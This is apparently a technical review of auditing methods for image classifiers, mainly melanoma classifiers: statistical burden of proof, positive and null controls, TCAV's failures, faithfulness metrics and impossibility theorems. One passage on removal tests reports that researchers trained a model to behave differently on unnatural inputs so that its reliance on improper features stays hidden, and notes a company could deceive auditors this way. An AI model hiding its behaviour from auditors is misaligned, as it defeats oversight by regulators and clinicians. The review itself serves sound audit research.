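Cen and Alur propose treating an audit formally as a hypothesis test. Let g(f) be a number that is zero or less when the system f meets a requirement. For a limit of 10% on false alarms, g(f) would be the false-alarm rate minus 0.10. The auditor begins with a presumption, the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. There are two possible presumptions:

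- Compliance: g(f) ≤ 0, unless the evidence shows otherwise.
- Non-compliance: g(f) > 0, unless the evidence shows otherwise.

The choice of presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. For example, in a test on 100 benign lesions with the usual 5% risk of error, an auditor who must presume compliance needs at least 16 false alarms to reject the classifier. If the presumption is non-compliance, the company needs four or fewer for approval. Five to 15 false alarms would overturn neither presumption, so the same classifier would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

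The presumption also affects how much evidence companies will offer. If the law presumes compliance, a company gains nothing by giving an auditor more data, because more data can only help to prove a violation. If the law presumes non-compliance, the company has to supply enough data to clear itself. Local Law 144 requires "statistically significant" audits but doesn't specify the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur note that a test result can be significant only if it rejects the presumption. So if the law presumes that a hiring tool is fair and the tool is fair, no amount of data will reliably produce the significant result the law demands.

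The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real violation. In the example above, a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would reach 16 false alarms only about 43% of the time, so it would pass more often than not if the auditor presumed compliance. With 400 lesions, the power rises to roughly 90%. Power also depends on access, because altered twins need far fewer cases but require an auditor who can send new inputs rather than only read a log of past decisions.

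*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) compares audits in which the auditor sees only decisions, sees scores between 0 and 1, or sees logits. It uses a sequential test with a tolerance δ, so that a small difference between two groups counts as compliance. In some audits that tested whether both groups receive positive decisions equally often, access to scores or logits substantially reduced the number of queries. The reduction was smaller when the difference was close to the tolerance, and many of those audits ended without a verdict.

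Richer outputs helped less reliably when the auditor compared only people who should have received a positive decision, which leaves fewer cases to query. For a melanoma classifier, this would mean comparing sensitivity between groups using only the melanoma cases. Two groups can also have different average logits and still receive the same decisions, so an audit of logits tests a related requirement rather than the one in the rule. Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge this and set a separate tolerance for each kind of output.

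Zhou and colleagues test a null hypothesis about the model and add a second one about the auditor. The first is that every group above a certain size meets the required accuracy, and the second is that the auditor's search will eventually settle on a group that doesn't. Rejecting the second hypothesis means that the model has passed this particular search. The researchers prove that, in the long run, a model that passes the search also passes for every such group, but only if the search is certain to find a failing group whenever one exists. A handful of cases picked by intuition doesn't meet that condition, and the proof doesn't cover combinations of concepts rarer than the minimum group size.

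### What would settle the dispute

An auditor could directly test whether real or generated cases give the better picture of a classifier, which statistical rules can't determine, by auditing the same model on both and comparing the findings with what happens in use. Rahman and colleagues did the first part. On real images, they related the logits of six melanoma classifiers to concept scores. Blood vessels had the largest weight in all six, and regression structures had a negative weight. On generated images, pigmentation had the largest effect, regression structures raised the logit by 2.17 on average, and blood vessels raised it by only 0.29.

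Both audits have limitations that could explain some of their disagreement. When concepts occur together in the real images, the influence attributed to each depends on the image collection. In the generated images, the setting for blood vessels also weakened other features, and a further analysis suggests that this hid part of the classifiers' response. The disagreement about regression structures remains unexplained, and the researchers had no outcomes from clinics that could show which audit was more accurate.

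To compare logged with generated cases, two teams could audit the same classifier before a clinic changes something that affects its images, such as the camera or the practice of marking lesions with ink. One team would use logged cases and the other generated ones, and each would write down how it expects false alarms and missed melanomas to change. The clinic would then have to establish the true diagnosis for the lesions the classifier flagged and for a random share of those it cleared, because some of the cleared lesions may be missed melanomas. If melanomas were as rare as in ISIC 2020, collecting 300 of them would require about 17,000 lesions.

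## Does an audit find what the model really uses?

An audit with well-chosen cases can still identify the wrong concept, and the result will often look convincing. Dermatologists expect a melanoma classifier to respond to dark, irregular pigment, so they will probably accept an audit that ranks pigmentation first. But they would be just as convinced by a faulty method that ranked pigmentation first for every classifier. Surprising findings are no easier to judge, because when an audit shows a response to hair, dermatologists can't tell from the result alone whether the classifier or the audit is at fault.

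Researchers can check an audit by running it on models for which they already know the answer. A positive control is a classifier trained to detect one chosen concept, which a working audit should rank first. A null classifier is trained on shuffled labels, which are unrelated to the images, so it shows what the audit reports when there is no real concept to find.

Kim and colleagues printed captions on photographs, and Abid and colleagues planted snow among the dog images. These tests also had known answers, but both signals were artificial. Rahman and colleagues wanted to know whether a method can recover the structures that dermatologists look for, so they trained their control models on those structures.

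### What each setting changes

They used the colour-corrected diffusion model, which has one setting for each of the seven concepts on the checklist. They moved each setting from 0 to 1 and scored all seven concepts in the resulting images with their second labelling model, which they had not used in training the diffusion model.

The settings for pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression structures (the faded areas of a lesion) worked reasonably well. From all four sets of starting points, each raised the score for its own concept more than any other setting did. The settings for blue-white veil, streaks, and dots and globules did not.

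A setting can meet this requirement and still change other concepts more than its own. The pigmentation setting raised the pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations of the scores for real images, but it raised the veil score by 7.2 and the score for streaks by 3.2. The setting for faded areas raised the veil score by 2.2, and the vessel setting lowered the pigment network score by 1.1. The veil figure may exaggerate the change, because veils are so rare in real images that their scores probably vary little, which makes any change look large in standard deviations. Even so, the audit measures a classifier's response to everything a setting changes, and Rahman and colleagues interpret their results that way.

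### A control that had learned the wrong concept

In the first test, each of two positive controls, one for pigmentation and one for the veil, had to have its own concept as the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of the four sets of starting points. A null classifier's largest effect also had to be less than a quarter of the typical largest effect for the melanoma classifiers.

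The pigmentation control passed with all four sets, but the veil control passed with none, so the audit was invalid under its own rule. The veil setting moved the veil control's logit by only 1.2, while the vessel and pigmentation settings each moved it by 4.9.

The audit may well have been right about this classifier, because the researchers had trained it on groups with high and low veil scores that differed far more in blood vessels than in veils. But the veil setting was one of the three that worked poorly, so the audit might have missed a response to veils even in a perfect control. The researchers did not build new controls for veils, streaks, or dots and globules, so the audit's ability to detect those three remains unproven.

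TCAV, which measures how a classifier's output responds to a step along a concept's direction in the classifier's activations, passed the veil control that the audit had failed. This doesn't count in TCAV's favour, because the images that defined "veil" for it were chosen using the same scores as the control's labels and so contained the same vessels. A circular method can therefore pass a badly built control even when a sound method fails it.

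### Matched controls

For the next test, the researchers used matched pairs of images to train four controls for each of the four concepts with working settings. Three controls used the ResNet-50 network design and one used ViT-B/16. A concept counted as valid if at least three of its controls passed.

All 16 passed, 13 of them from all four sets of starting points. The other three, all controls for faded areas, each fell short from one set, where the vessel setting had a slightly larger effect.

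A weakness remained, because the same model had supplied the scores that defined the controls and the scores that trained the generator. If that model mistook shadows for pigment, the control would learn to detect shadows, the pigmentation setting would draw them, and the audit would pass even though neither involved pigment. The researchers therefore built new controls with scores from their second labelling model. All 12 passed, but there were too few pairs to test faded areas again. The four controls for each concept share their training pairs, so the 12 passes count as three successes, one each for pigment network, vessels and pigmentation.

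The researchers also tested their own version of TCAV and one from Captum, a public software library. They tested an observational method too, which fits the classifier's logits on real photographs to the seven concept scores and the average colour.

| Method | Controls from the first labelling model | Controls from the second | Agreement between training runs | Agreement between different classifiers |
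|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing concepts in generated images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Observational method | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 (circular) | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| TCAV, the researchers' version | 11 of 16 | Not tested | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The agreement figures are rank correlations between the concept effects found in two classifiers, where 1 means the effects rank in the same order in both. The observational method's 12 passes are circular because it explained those controls using the same scores that defined them.

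Passing shows that an audit can find what a control was trained to detect, but the control may not use exactly that. For example, a network trained to detect pigmentation might rely on overall darkness, because matching balanced only the concepts that someone had scored.

### Why TCAV gives only zeros and ones at some layers

Of the scores from Captum's version of TCAV, 95.8% were exactly 0 or 1. This follows from how many image classifiers end. After the last main layer of a ResNet-50, the network only averages the activations over the image, which gives a vector h, and computes the logit as a weighted sum:

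z = w · h + b

The gradient of z with respect to h is w for every image. TCAV takes the dot product of this gradient and the concept vector v, so every image has the same sensitivity, w · v. If w · v is positive, all images count as sensitive to the concept and the score is 1; otherwise the score is 0. With v = (0.6, 0.8), w = (2, −1) gives a sensitivity of 0.4 and a score of 1, while w = (1, −1) gives −0.2 and a score of 0. Because the score depends only on the sign of w · v, a concept that hardly matters can score 1, just like one that dominates the decision.

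Null classifiers also have a w, so they get extreme scores too. In the researchers' version of TCAV, the largest effect for the shuffled-label classifier was 83% of the typical largest effect for the melanoma classifiers. This was 90% in the last layers and 65% in the middle layers, so moving to an earlier layer helps only partly.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that this explains part of TCAV's weak result. It can't explain most of their own version's failures, because four of the five failed controls were ViT-B/16 networks, which don't end this way. They limit their conclusion to the versions and layers they tested.

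### What classifiers trained on shuffled labels respond to

The audit seemed to raise no false alarms on the first null classifier because effects were measured in logits. The largest effect was 0.091 logits, against a typical 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. But the null classifier's logits also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on real images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. Its largest effect was therefore about 0.76 standard deviations, which is not small. Effects in logits are comparable only between classifiers whose logits vary about equally, because multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten makes every effect ten times larger without changing how it ranks images.

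The researchers then trained 17 more null classifiers and divided each effect by the standard deviation of the classifier's logits. They found three problems with their own statistics:

- Of all the combinations of null classifier, concept and starting points, 13% came out as positive and significant.
- Four of the 18 null classifiers would have passed as positive controls for pigmentation, and one as a control for pigment network.
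- Pigmentation had the largest effect in 11 of the 18, although the effect was weak.

The significance test was right that these networks' logits rose with the setting. A network trained on meaningless labels still computes something from the image, and darkening the lesion changes the image a great deal. The test shows whether one network responds, but not whether training it to recognize melanomas contributed to the response. To find that out, the auditor has to compare the network with others that weren't trained to recognize melanomas.

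The pigmentation ranking is the clearest warning against trusting a finding because it is plausible. Pigmentation ranked first in those 11 networks, as a dermatologist would expect, even though the networks had learned nothing about melanoma.

The size of a concept's effect separates the controls from the null classifiers better than its rank does. To calculate a margin for each control, the researchers took the effect of its target concept, subtracted the largest effect of any other concept and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the logits. All eight controls for pigment network, all eight for vessels and seven of the eight for pigmentation had larger margins than every null classifier. The margins for faded areas were close to zero, so the four passes for that concept mean little. The researchers devised this margin after seeing the results, and it still needs to be tested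 on new controls.

### The response to pigmentation

The finding about pigmentation held for all 15 melanoma classifiers, including nine that the researchers trained later from different random starting values. The effect averaged 3.12 logits, and in 12 of the 15 it was larger than the effects of the other three tested concepts. Pigmentation also raised the logits of all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, a separate collection of 10,015 skin images, by an average of 4.01.

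The pigmentation effect, divided by the spread of the logits, averaged 1.01 in the six main melanoma classifiers and 0.23 in the null classifiers. Five of the six main classifiers exceeded 0.88, the 95th percentile of the null classifiers. With only 18 null classifiers, the comparison can't produce a p-value below 1/19, or 0.053, so the researchers don't call it a significance test.

The pigmentation effect varied between training runs of the same type of network, with a standard deviation of 0.73 logits. This is about as large as the uncertainty reported for a single network, where the intervals extended an average of 0.72 logits on either side of the estimate. An auditor who tests one trained copy therefore can't say precisely how the next version will respond.

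Because the pigmentation setting also added veil, the veil may have caused the change in the logit. To check, the researchers fitted the change in the logit to the measured changes in all seven concepts and in colour. The veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the pigmentation effect, while the change in pigmentation contributed 0.38 to 1.38 logits and the change in colour 0.38 to 1.40. But all the measured changes together explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the logit change, so features that nobody measured could account for much of the rest.

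The study has other limits. The generated images are only 128 pixels wide, and no dermatologist checked whether the pigment in them looks irregular or just darker. The audit of the HAM10000 classifiers used the same generator, so it shows that the finding holds for other classifiers but not that a different generator would give the same result. The veil analysis, like the margins, was chosen after the results were known.

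The two labelling models may also share errors, and how much this matters depends on the kind of error. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) derives a condition for concepts learned from a model's labels instead of true ones. Wrong labels do no harm if, for every feature f_j that the network computes,

Σ_i [label(x_i) − truth(x_i)] · f_j(x_i) = 0

Suppose half of 1,000 images have a pink tint, and the feature is 1 for those and −1 for the rest. Suppose also that the labelling model wrongly marks 50 images and misses 50 others. If both kinds of error are spread evenly over pink and non-pink images, the sum is 0. If all the wrong marks fall on pink images and all the misses on non-pink images, the sum is 50 + 50 = 100, and the learned concept will partly mean "pink". The labels are 90% accurate in both cases, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the difference.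 Controls labelled by a second model would reveal it only if that model didn't make the same mistake.

### Known answers from edited reviews

With text, researchers can get known answers for the model they are auditing. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each rewrite changed a single aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise). The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five people checked each rewrite, and five gave each text an overall rating. Gat and colleagues later used these rewrites to test their language models.

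As in those tests, a method's error is the average distance between its estimates and the true effects. If making the food terrible lowers the predicted rating from 3.8 to 2.6 stars, the true effect is −1.2, and a method that estimates −0.7 is off by 0.5.

Abraham and colleagues compared several leading methods, including TCAV and a method that predicts the model's output from concept labels, much like the observational method in the melanoma study. As a simple baseline, they found another review with the same aspect ratings as the rewritten text and used the model's output for that review. Most of the methods did no better than this baseline.

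This test is stricter than a positive control because a method has to estimate the size of each effect for each review, not just identify which concept comes first. It is also somewhat unfair to TCAV, which Abraham and colleagues had to adapt because it was designed to describe a whole class.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu et al., 2022) trains a second model to imitate the first and predict how it would respond if a given aspect of a review changed. One version learned from 19,684 pairs of original and rewritten reviews, and another from 74,574 pairs of unrelated reviews whose ratings differed in one aspect. Both beat the earlier methods on the same reviews. The result with unrelated pairs is encouraging for fields where nobody can write or draw the altered version. But it may not carry over to photographs, because a review's aspect ratings cover most of what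 determines its overall rating, while seven checklist scores describe much less of a photograph.

### Testing the tests

Many methods come with a faithfulness score, meant to measure how well an explanation reflects the model's computation. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tested these scores on a network's last layer, where the correct answer is known because the layer's own weights are a perfect explanation. For each class, the weight vector's direction serves as the concept and its length as the concept's importance. The researchers then spoiled this explanation in two steps, first replacing the importances with random numbers and then making the concepts random too. A sound measure should give a perfect score at the start and a worse score after each step.

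Two existing measures failed. One ignores the importances, so it gave a perfect score even when they were random. The other trains a small network to reconstruct the output from the concepts. This network matched the classifier's answer for 9% of the images with the perfect explanation and for 98% with the completely random one.

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, computes each class's logit as a plain weighted sum of the concepts and compares the resulting probabilities with the network's:

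error = ½ · Σ |p_i − p̂_i|

Here p_i is the network's probability for class i, and p̂_i is the probability computed from the explanation. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2. The average error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 with everything random.

They then measured seven methods that extract concepts automatically, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object.

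| Method | Same answer as the network | Error in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Agreement with the network's answer is a poor measure of whether an explanation finds what the network really uses. The explanation with random importances reached 97.5% agreement, so ICE's 98.9% is unimpressive. CRAFT's error was almost as high as the random explanation's.

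The SURF benchmark puts some of these methods at a disadvantage. Most find the concepts for each class using only images of that class, but SURF also tests them on images of every other class. A weighted sum also suits CRAFT and ICE badly, because they don't calculate concept values by a simple projection. Kumar and Ahuja reply that a person reading an explanation can do little more than add up the concepts. They acknowledge that SURF works only for a network's last layer. A low error shows that the concepts reproduce the network's output, but a person may still have named them incorrectly.

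A common test, which removes the most important concepts and measures how far the output falls, can be unreliable. Setting activations or pixels to zero may not remove a concept cleanly, and it can produce inputs unlike any real image, on which the network behaves unpredictably. Researchers have trained a model to behave differently on such inputs, which hid its dependence on features it should not have used. A company could use the same method to deceive an auditor.

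### Predictable is not the same as correct

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, measure how dependable an explanation is, because they have no known answers to check it against. They took 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four collections, and divided each into about seven regions. They blacked out regions in 50 combinations per photograph and recorded how the scores changed for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve enters the eye. The scores came from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and from a vision-language model that answered a fixed question. Neither model made a diagnosis, so the study tests how models label concepts rather than how a classifier uses them.

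They measured what they call faithfulness as the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence they covered and how much its score changed. For vessels, the vision-language model's correlation was between 0.58 and 0.71, and significant in all four collections. MedSAM's correlation was significant in 3 of the 12 combinations of concept and collection. They also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and measured how much of the explanation stayed the same, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the date added, MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc scored 0.96 to 0.98, and the vision-language model's scored 0.43 to 0.67.

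These figures can expose an explanation that changes for no good reason, but good figures don't show that an explanation is correct. An explanation that never changed at all would score a perfect 1 for stability. MedSAM's results for lesions in one collection are another example. A simple model predicted the changes in the lesion score well (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the correlation with the covered evidence was 0.66, the highest for MedSAM in any collection. But when Mollapour and colleagues checked whether the regions that mattered most were the ones with lesions, the AUC was 0.18, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Regions with lesions tended to matter less to the score than regions without them.

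The same check is of little use for the vision-language model, because in two collections many of the published accuracy figures match the paper's quality-of-fit figures to four decimals. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't prove that a concept causes a model's output, and that blacked-out regions may not look like anything that could appear in a retina.

### Observation and intervention disagree

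The matched controls did not explain why the observational method and the generated images disagreed about the real melanoma classifiers, since both found the right concept in every control. Vessels ranked first in photographs but hardly mattered in generated images. Faded areas were associated with lower logits in photographs but raised them in generated images.

Rahman and colleagues point out that matched controls are an easy test for an observational method. Matching breaks up the usual combinations of concepts, so a control learns one concept largely in isolation, whereas the melanoma classifiers learned from images in which the concepts occur together.

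A method can pass the controls and still mislead. Suppose a classifier adds 1 logit for each standard deviation of pigmentation and ignores vessels. Suppose also that the two concepts have a correlation of 0.6, and that half of the variation in the pigmentation scores is labelling error. The fitted weights will be about 0.55 for pigmentation and 0.37 for vessels. The method passes because pigmentation comes first, even though it gives substantial weight to vessels, which the classifier ignores. With somewhat larger labelling errors, vessels would come first.

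The intervention also has a fault called cross-talk, in which setting one concept changes others. When the researchers separated these effects for vessels, they found that the change in vessels raised the logits of the six classifiers by 0.40 to 1.25, while the weakening of other concepts lowered them by 0.12 to 0.77. The classifiers therefore do seem to respond to vessels, and the two methods disagree less than they first appeared to. In the HAM10000 classifiers, vessels contributed negatively. Those classifiers learned to tell melanoma from every other diagnosis in their collection, including other conditions with prominent vessels, so vessels may have counted as evidence against melanoma.

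The disagreement about faded areas remains, and the evidence on both sides is weak. The negative link in real photographs was no stronger than in the null classifiers. The positive effect in generated images was stronger than in the null classifiers, but it did not recur in the HAM10000 classifiers. The controls for this concept also had margins near zero.

Both methods already pass the matched controls, so adding more would not decide between them. Deciding would take a classifier that has learned from concepts that occur together, and a way to change one of them exactly. Goyal and colleagues had both in their drawings of red and green bars. There are fewer ways to do this with skin, but one is to press a dermatoscope firmly against it, which squeezes the blood out of small vessels. A clinic could photograph the same lesions under light and firm pressure and compare the logits. Firm pressure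 also makes the skin paler, so the auditor would have to measure the effect of that colour change separately.

Dermatologists could direct an illustrator to paint a faded area into a few dozen photographs of lesions. As a control, the illustrator could retouch an area of the same size without changing its appearance. The two methods give opposite results on whether faded areas raise or lower the logits, so even imperfect paintings could show which result is correct.

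## What an audit establishes about the whole model and the product in use

Even if an auditor chooses the cases well and identifies the right concept, readers may conclude too much from the result. The auditor has tested a limited set of inputs, but doctors and regulators want to know how the model will behave on others. A global claim is a statement about a model's behaviour on all inputs of a stated kind. The table sorts five global claims roughly from weakest to strongest.

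| Claim | Example for a melanoma classifier | Evidence needed | Can a sample supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | Ink causes a false alarm on some benign lesion | One confirmed case | Yes |
| A concept has an average effect in a stated population | Irregular pigmentation raises the logit by 2 on average among this clinic's patients | Random cases from that population, and a change to the concept alone | Yes, within a margin of error |
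| The failure rate is below a limit | The classifier misses fewer than 1% of melanomas on dark skin | Random cases with known diagnoses | Yes, with a stated risk of error |
| The model never does something | Ink never changes the answer | A proof, or a test of every possible input | No |
| The model relies on nothing else | Only the seven checklist concepts affect the answer | A proof that nothing outside the list can change the output | No |

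One case can show that a failure exists. But if an image generator produced the failing image, the auditor still needs a photograph with a reliable diagnosis to show that the classifier also fails in a clinic.

An upper limit on the failure rate doesn't rule out failures. If an app makes no errors on 300 independent cases, its error rate is probably below about 1%, but it could still make almost 10,000 errors when checking a million lesions.

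No sample can establish that a model never does something. A classifier that errs on one image in a million would pass 10,000 random tests about 99% of the time. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that without further assumptions, a finite number of queries to a black-box system provides no general guarantees. Testing every input is possible only when there are few of them, as with a model that takes only seven yes-or-no concepts. Proofs can cover infinitely many inputs, but AuditAI's proofs cover only codes close to those of particular images.

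To show that a model relies on nothing else, the auditor would also have to rule out concepts that nobody has named. The claim could mean that nothing else can change the model's answer, or that the model uses nothing else to reach it. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls a property testable if any two models that give the same answer to every input must also agree on that property. Whether hair can change the answer is testable in this sense, but how the model reaches its answer is not. If one network ignored hair and another measured it and then cancelled its influence, the two could still give identical answers to every photograph, and an auditor could not tell them apart with any number of queries.

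*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an error-free explanation of a model must be as complex as the model itself, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. This is a reason to distrust any explanation presented as both short and complete. Explanations for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler. A short list of the concepts a classifier depends on could still be complete, but if the classifier combined seven concepts in a very complicated way, people who knew only the list could not predict its answers.

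### Three ways averages mislead

An average effect can be correct and still be misleading about the model. Suppose irregular pigmentation raises the logit by 2 on light skin and lowers it by 2 on dark skin, and half of the patients have each skin type. The average effect is zero. But for patients who start at a logit of 0, a probability of 50%, irregular pigmentation raises the probability to 88% on light skin and lowers it to 12% on dark skin.

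TCAV would miss this too, because its score would be 0.5. An auditor with matched pairs can find the problem by plotting each pair's difference before averaging, because the differences will form two clusters, at +2 and −2. The auditor would need a record of each patient's skin tone to find out that skin tone separates the clusters.

Averages can also conceal a combination of concepts. Suppose a classifier raises the alarm when exactly one of two concepts, ink and hair, is present:

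| | No hair | Hair |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | No alarm | Alarm |
| Ink | Alarm | No alarm |

Adding ink to an image turns the alarm on if there is no hair and off if there is. If each concept appears in half of the images, independently of the other, the average effects of ink and hair are both zero, even though the two concepts together completely determine whether the alarm is on. If only 20% of the images had ink, adding hair would turn the alarm on in the 80% without ink and off in the rest, so its average effect would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An auditor who balances the sample so that every concept appears in half of the cases may therefore make the effects cancel out.

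To address this, the auditor can vary both concepts and calculate their interaction, which is the effect of ink with hair minus the effect of ink without hair. Here it is −1 − 1 = −2, whereas it would be zero if the two effects added up. Seven concepts form 21 pairs, which is manageable, but larger combinations can also matter. Suppose a classifier flagged an image whenever an odd number of the seven concepts was present, and each concept was present in half of the images independently of the others. Its average output would be the same however the auditor set any six of the concepts, so the auditor would have to vary all seven together to detect the rule.

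Finally, average effects can't show whether the model responds to a concept missing from the list, such as ink in an audit of the seven checklist concepts.

An auditor can sometimes tell that a concept is missing because the listed ones can't reproduce the model's output. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, study this for concepts that a program extracts from a network's activations. An encoder turns the activations into concept values, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from those values. Kůr and colleagues prove that the error in the rebuilt activations sets an upper limit on how much of the model's output the concepts can fail to reproduce. A small error is therefore evidence that nothing important is missing, but only for images like those the auditor used. If none of those images showed ink on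 the skin, the error could be small even though the concepts leave out ink.

### How many cases it takes to check an explanation

Some products explain each decision to the person it affects. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) give the example of a company that screens job applications and controls both the model and the explanations, so it could easily make its explanations look fair. Users who don't trust the provider could pool the decisions and explanations they received and check them for consistency. The paper calculates how many cases this check would take.

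In one audit setup, an explanation of a decision consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. For example, the rule might be that the model invites every applicant with similar qualifications and at least five years' experience. The auditor receives randomly drawn cases, each with its decision and explanation, but cannot choose them. An explanation counts as bad if its rule disagrees with the model on at least a share γ of the cases in its region. The auditor wants to estimate how many cases have bad explanations.

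Checking a rule requires other cases from the same region, so the difficulty depends on the locality λ, the probability that a random case falls in the smallest region. If λ is one in a million, 10,000 random cases will include an average of 0.01 from that region.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method there are a model and a set of explanations that defeat it. The estimate will be wrong with a probability of at least one third if the number of cases is no larger than

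n = c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants, and ε is the larger of two tolerances, one for the threshold γ and one for the estimated share of bad explanations. When ε is small, n is nearly proportional to 1/λ, so regions a thousand times smaller require almost a thousand times as many cases. The paper also describes a method that needs a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors, so the check is feasible when regions are large.

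The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48, γ below 1/3, and λ below the square of the second tolerance. The data must also contain a feature, such as body weight, that varies finely enough that no two cases have the same value.

Regions tend to be small when the data have many dimensions. In one constructed example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. Any straight-line rule for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. That limit is one case in 729 for seven dimensions and less than one in a billion for 20. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that common explanations of image classifiers also have tiny regions, but they did not measure this.

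The theorem implies that patients would have difficulty checking an app by comparing their results. It doesn't apply to auditors who can send their own images, because they can produce as many cases in a region as they need. It also doesn't cover explanations based on Shapley values, which have no clear region.

Describing cases by a few concepts instead of pixels limits how small a region can be. Seven yes-or-no concepts allow only 128 combinations, so no region can be smaller than the rarest of them, and the condition about finely varying features doesn't hold. But a rule in these terms can be fully accurate only if the classifier gives the same answer to all images with the same seven values, which a classifier that also responds to lighting or hair doesn't do.

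### What a single counterfactual can reveal

For simple models, a truthful explanation can replace thousands of tests. Yadav and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether a feature can ever change a model's answer. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the answer in one pair out of 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding such a pair.

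Suppose instead that the model's owner answers each query with a counterfactual, the closest input that would receive a different output. For a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, one counterfactual is enough to show whether the classifier uses a given feature. If the weights are 3, 0 and 4 and the threshold is 5, the input (0, 0, 0) falls below the threshold, and the closest point at which the output changes is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The shortest route to the threshold always changes the features in proportion to their weights. Since the second feature stays at 0, its weight must be zero, so the classifier ignores it for every input.

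Other explanations help less. In the worst case, an anchor, which describes a region where the answer stays the same, may give the auditor no information beyond the answer. If a decision tree reveals the path behind each answer, the auditor may need as many queries as the tree has nodes. In experiments on standard datasets, both kinds of explanation reduced the number of queries much more than in these worst cases.

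The single-query result depends on strong assumptions. It requires that the auditor knows the model is linear, that the owner answers truthfully, and that the counterfactual is the closest among all possible inputs, not just those in the training data. The result could apply to the step from scores to answer in a concept bottleneck model that adds up weighted concept scores, but not to a deep network that works on photographs. The altered images in DeGrave and colleagues' audit show what changes the answer for particular lesions, but the answer for another lesion may depend on something else.

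### Do the impossibility theorems apply to concepts?

Attribution methods divide a model's output among its input features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the best-known methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorems cover complete and linear methods applied to any moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks. A method is complete if the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline input. It is linear if each feature's contribution to the sum of two models equals the sum of its contributions to each model.

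Completeness can be a problem even when a model has only one feature. Suppose the feature is pigmentation, which ranges from 0 to 1 with a baseline of 0. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as pigmentation increases. In model B, it rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. For a lesion with pigmentation 1, any complete method must assign pigmentation a contribution of 1 in both models. But making the lesion slightly lighter would lower the score in model A and raise it in model B, so a doctor can't tell from the contribution which way the score would move.

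Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems concern a model's inputs, and concepts are usually not inputs. In a concept bottleneck model, however, concept scores are the inputs to the part that produces the answer, so the theorems should apply directly to that part if it is complex enough, which a simple weighted sum is not. The same argument seems to hold for concepts extracted from a network's activations, because the later layers also turn concept values into an output. Kůr and colleagues establish when the contributions of such concepts add up to the model's prediction. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but the impossibility theorems assume the same kind of completeness, so passing the check doesn't exempt a method from them.

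The theorems do not cover TCAV or the causal concept effect, because neither divides up the output, but both can still lead to similar mistakes. An auditor who compares only pigmentation 0 with pigmentation 1 will find an effect of 1 in both model A and model B. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly, which they find can work better than many complex attribution methods. In this example, one more run at 0.5 would distinguish the two models.

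### Do concept explanations hold on new images?

An explanation of a model's general behaviour should be the same whichever images the auditor uses. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They explain a behaviour, such as classifying trucks as cars, with small sets of concepts. Some sets are sufficient, meaning the model's answer stays the same when every other concept is erased, and others are necessary, meaning the answer changes when they are erased. Because the sets can contain several concepts, this method can find combinations that tests of single concepts miss.

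The researchers erase concepts from a network's activations, not from the image. They locate each concept by mapping the activations to CLIP's vectors, much as Mangal and colleagues did. They examine five classifiers of everyday objects or satellite images, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts.

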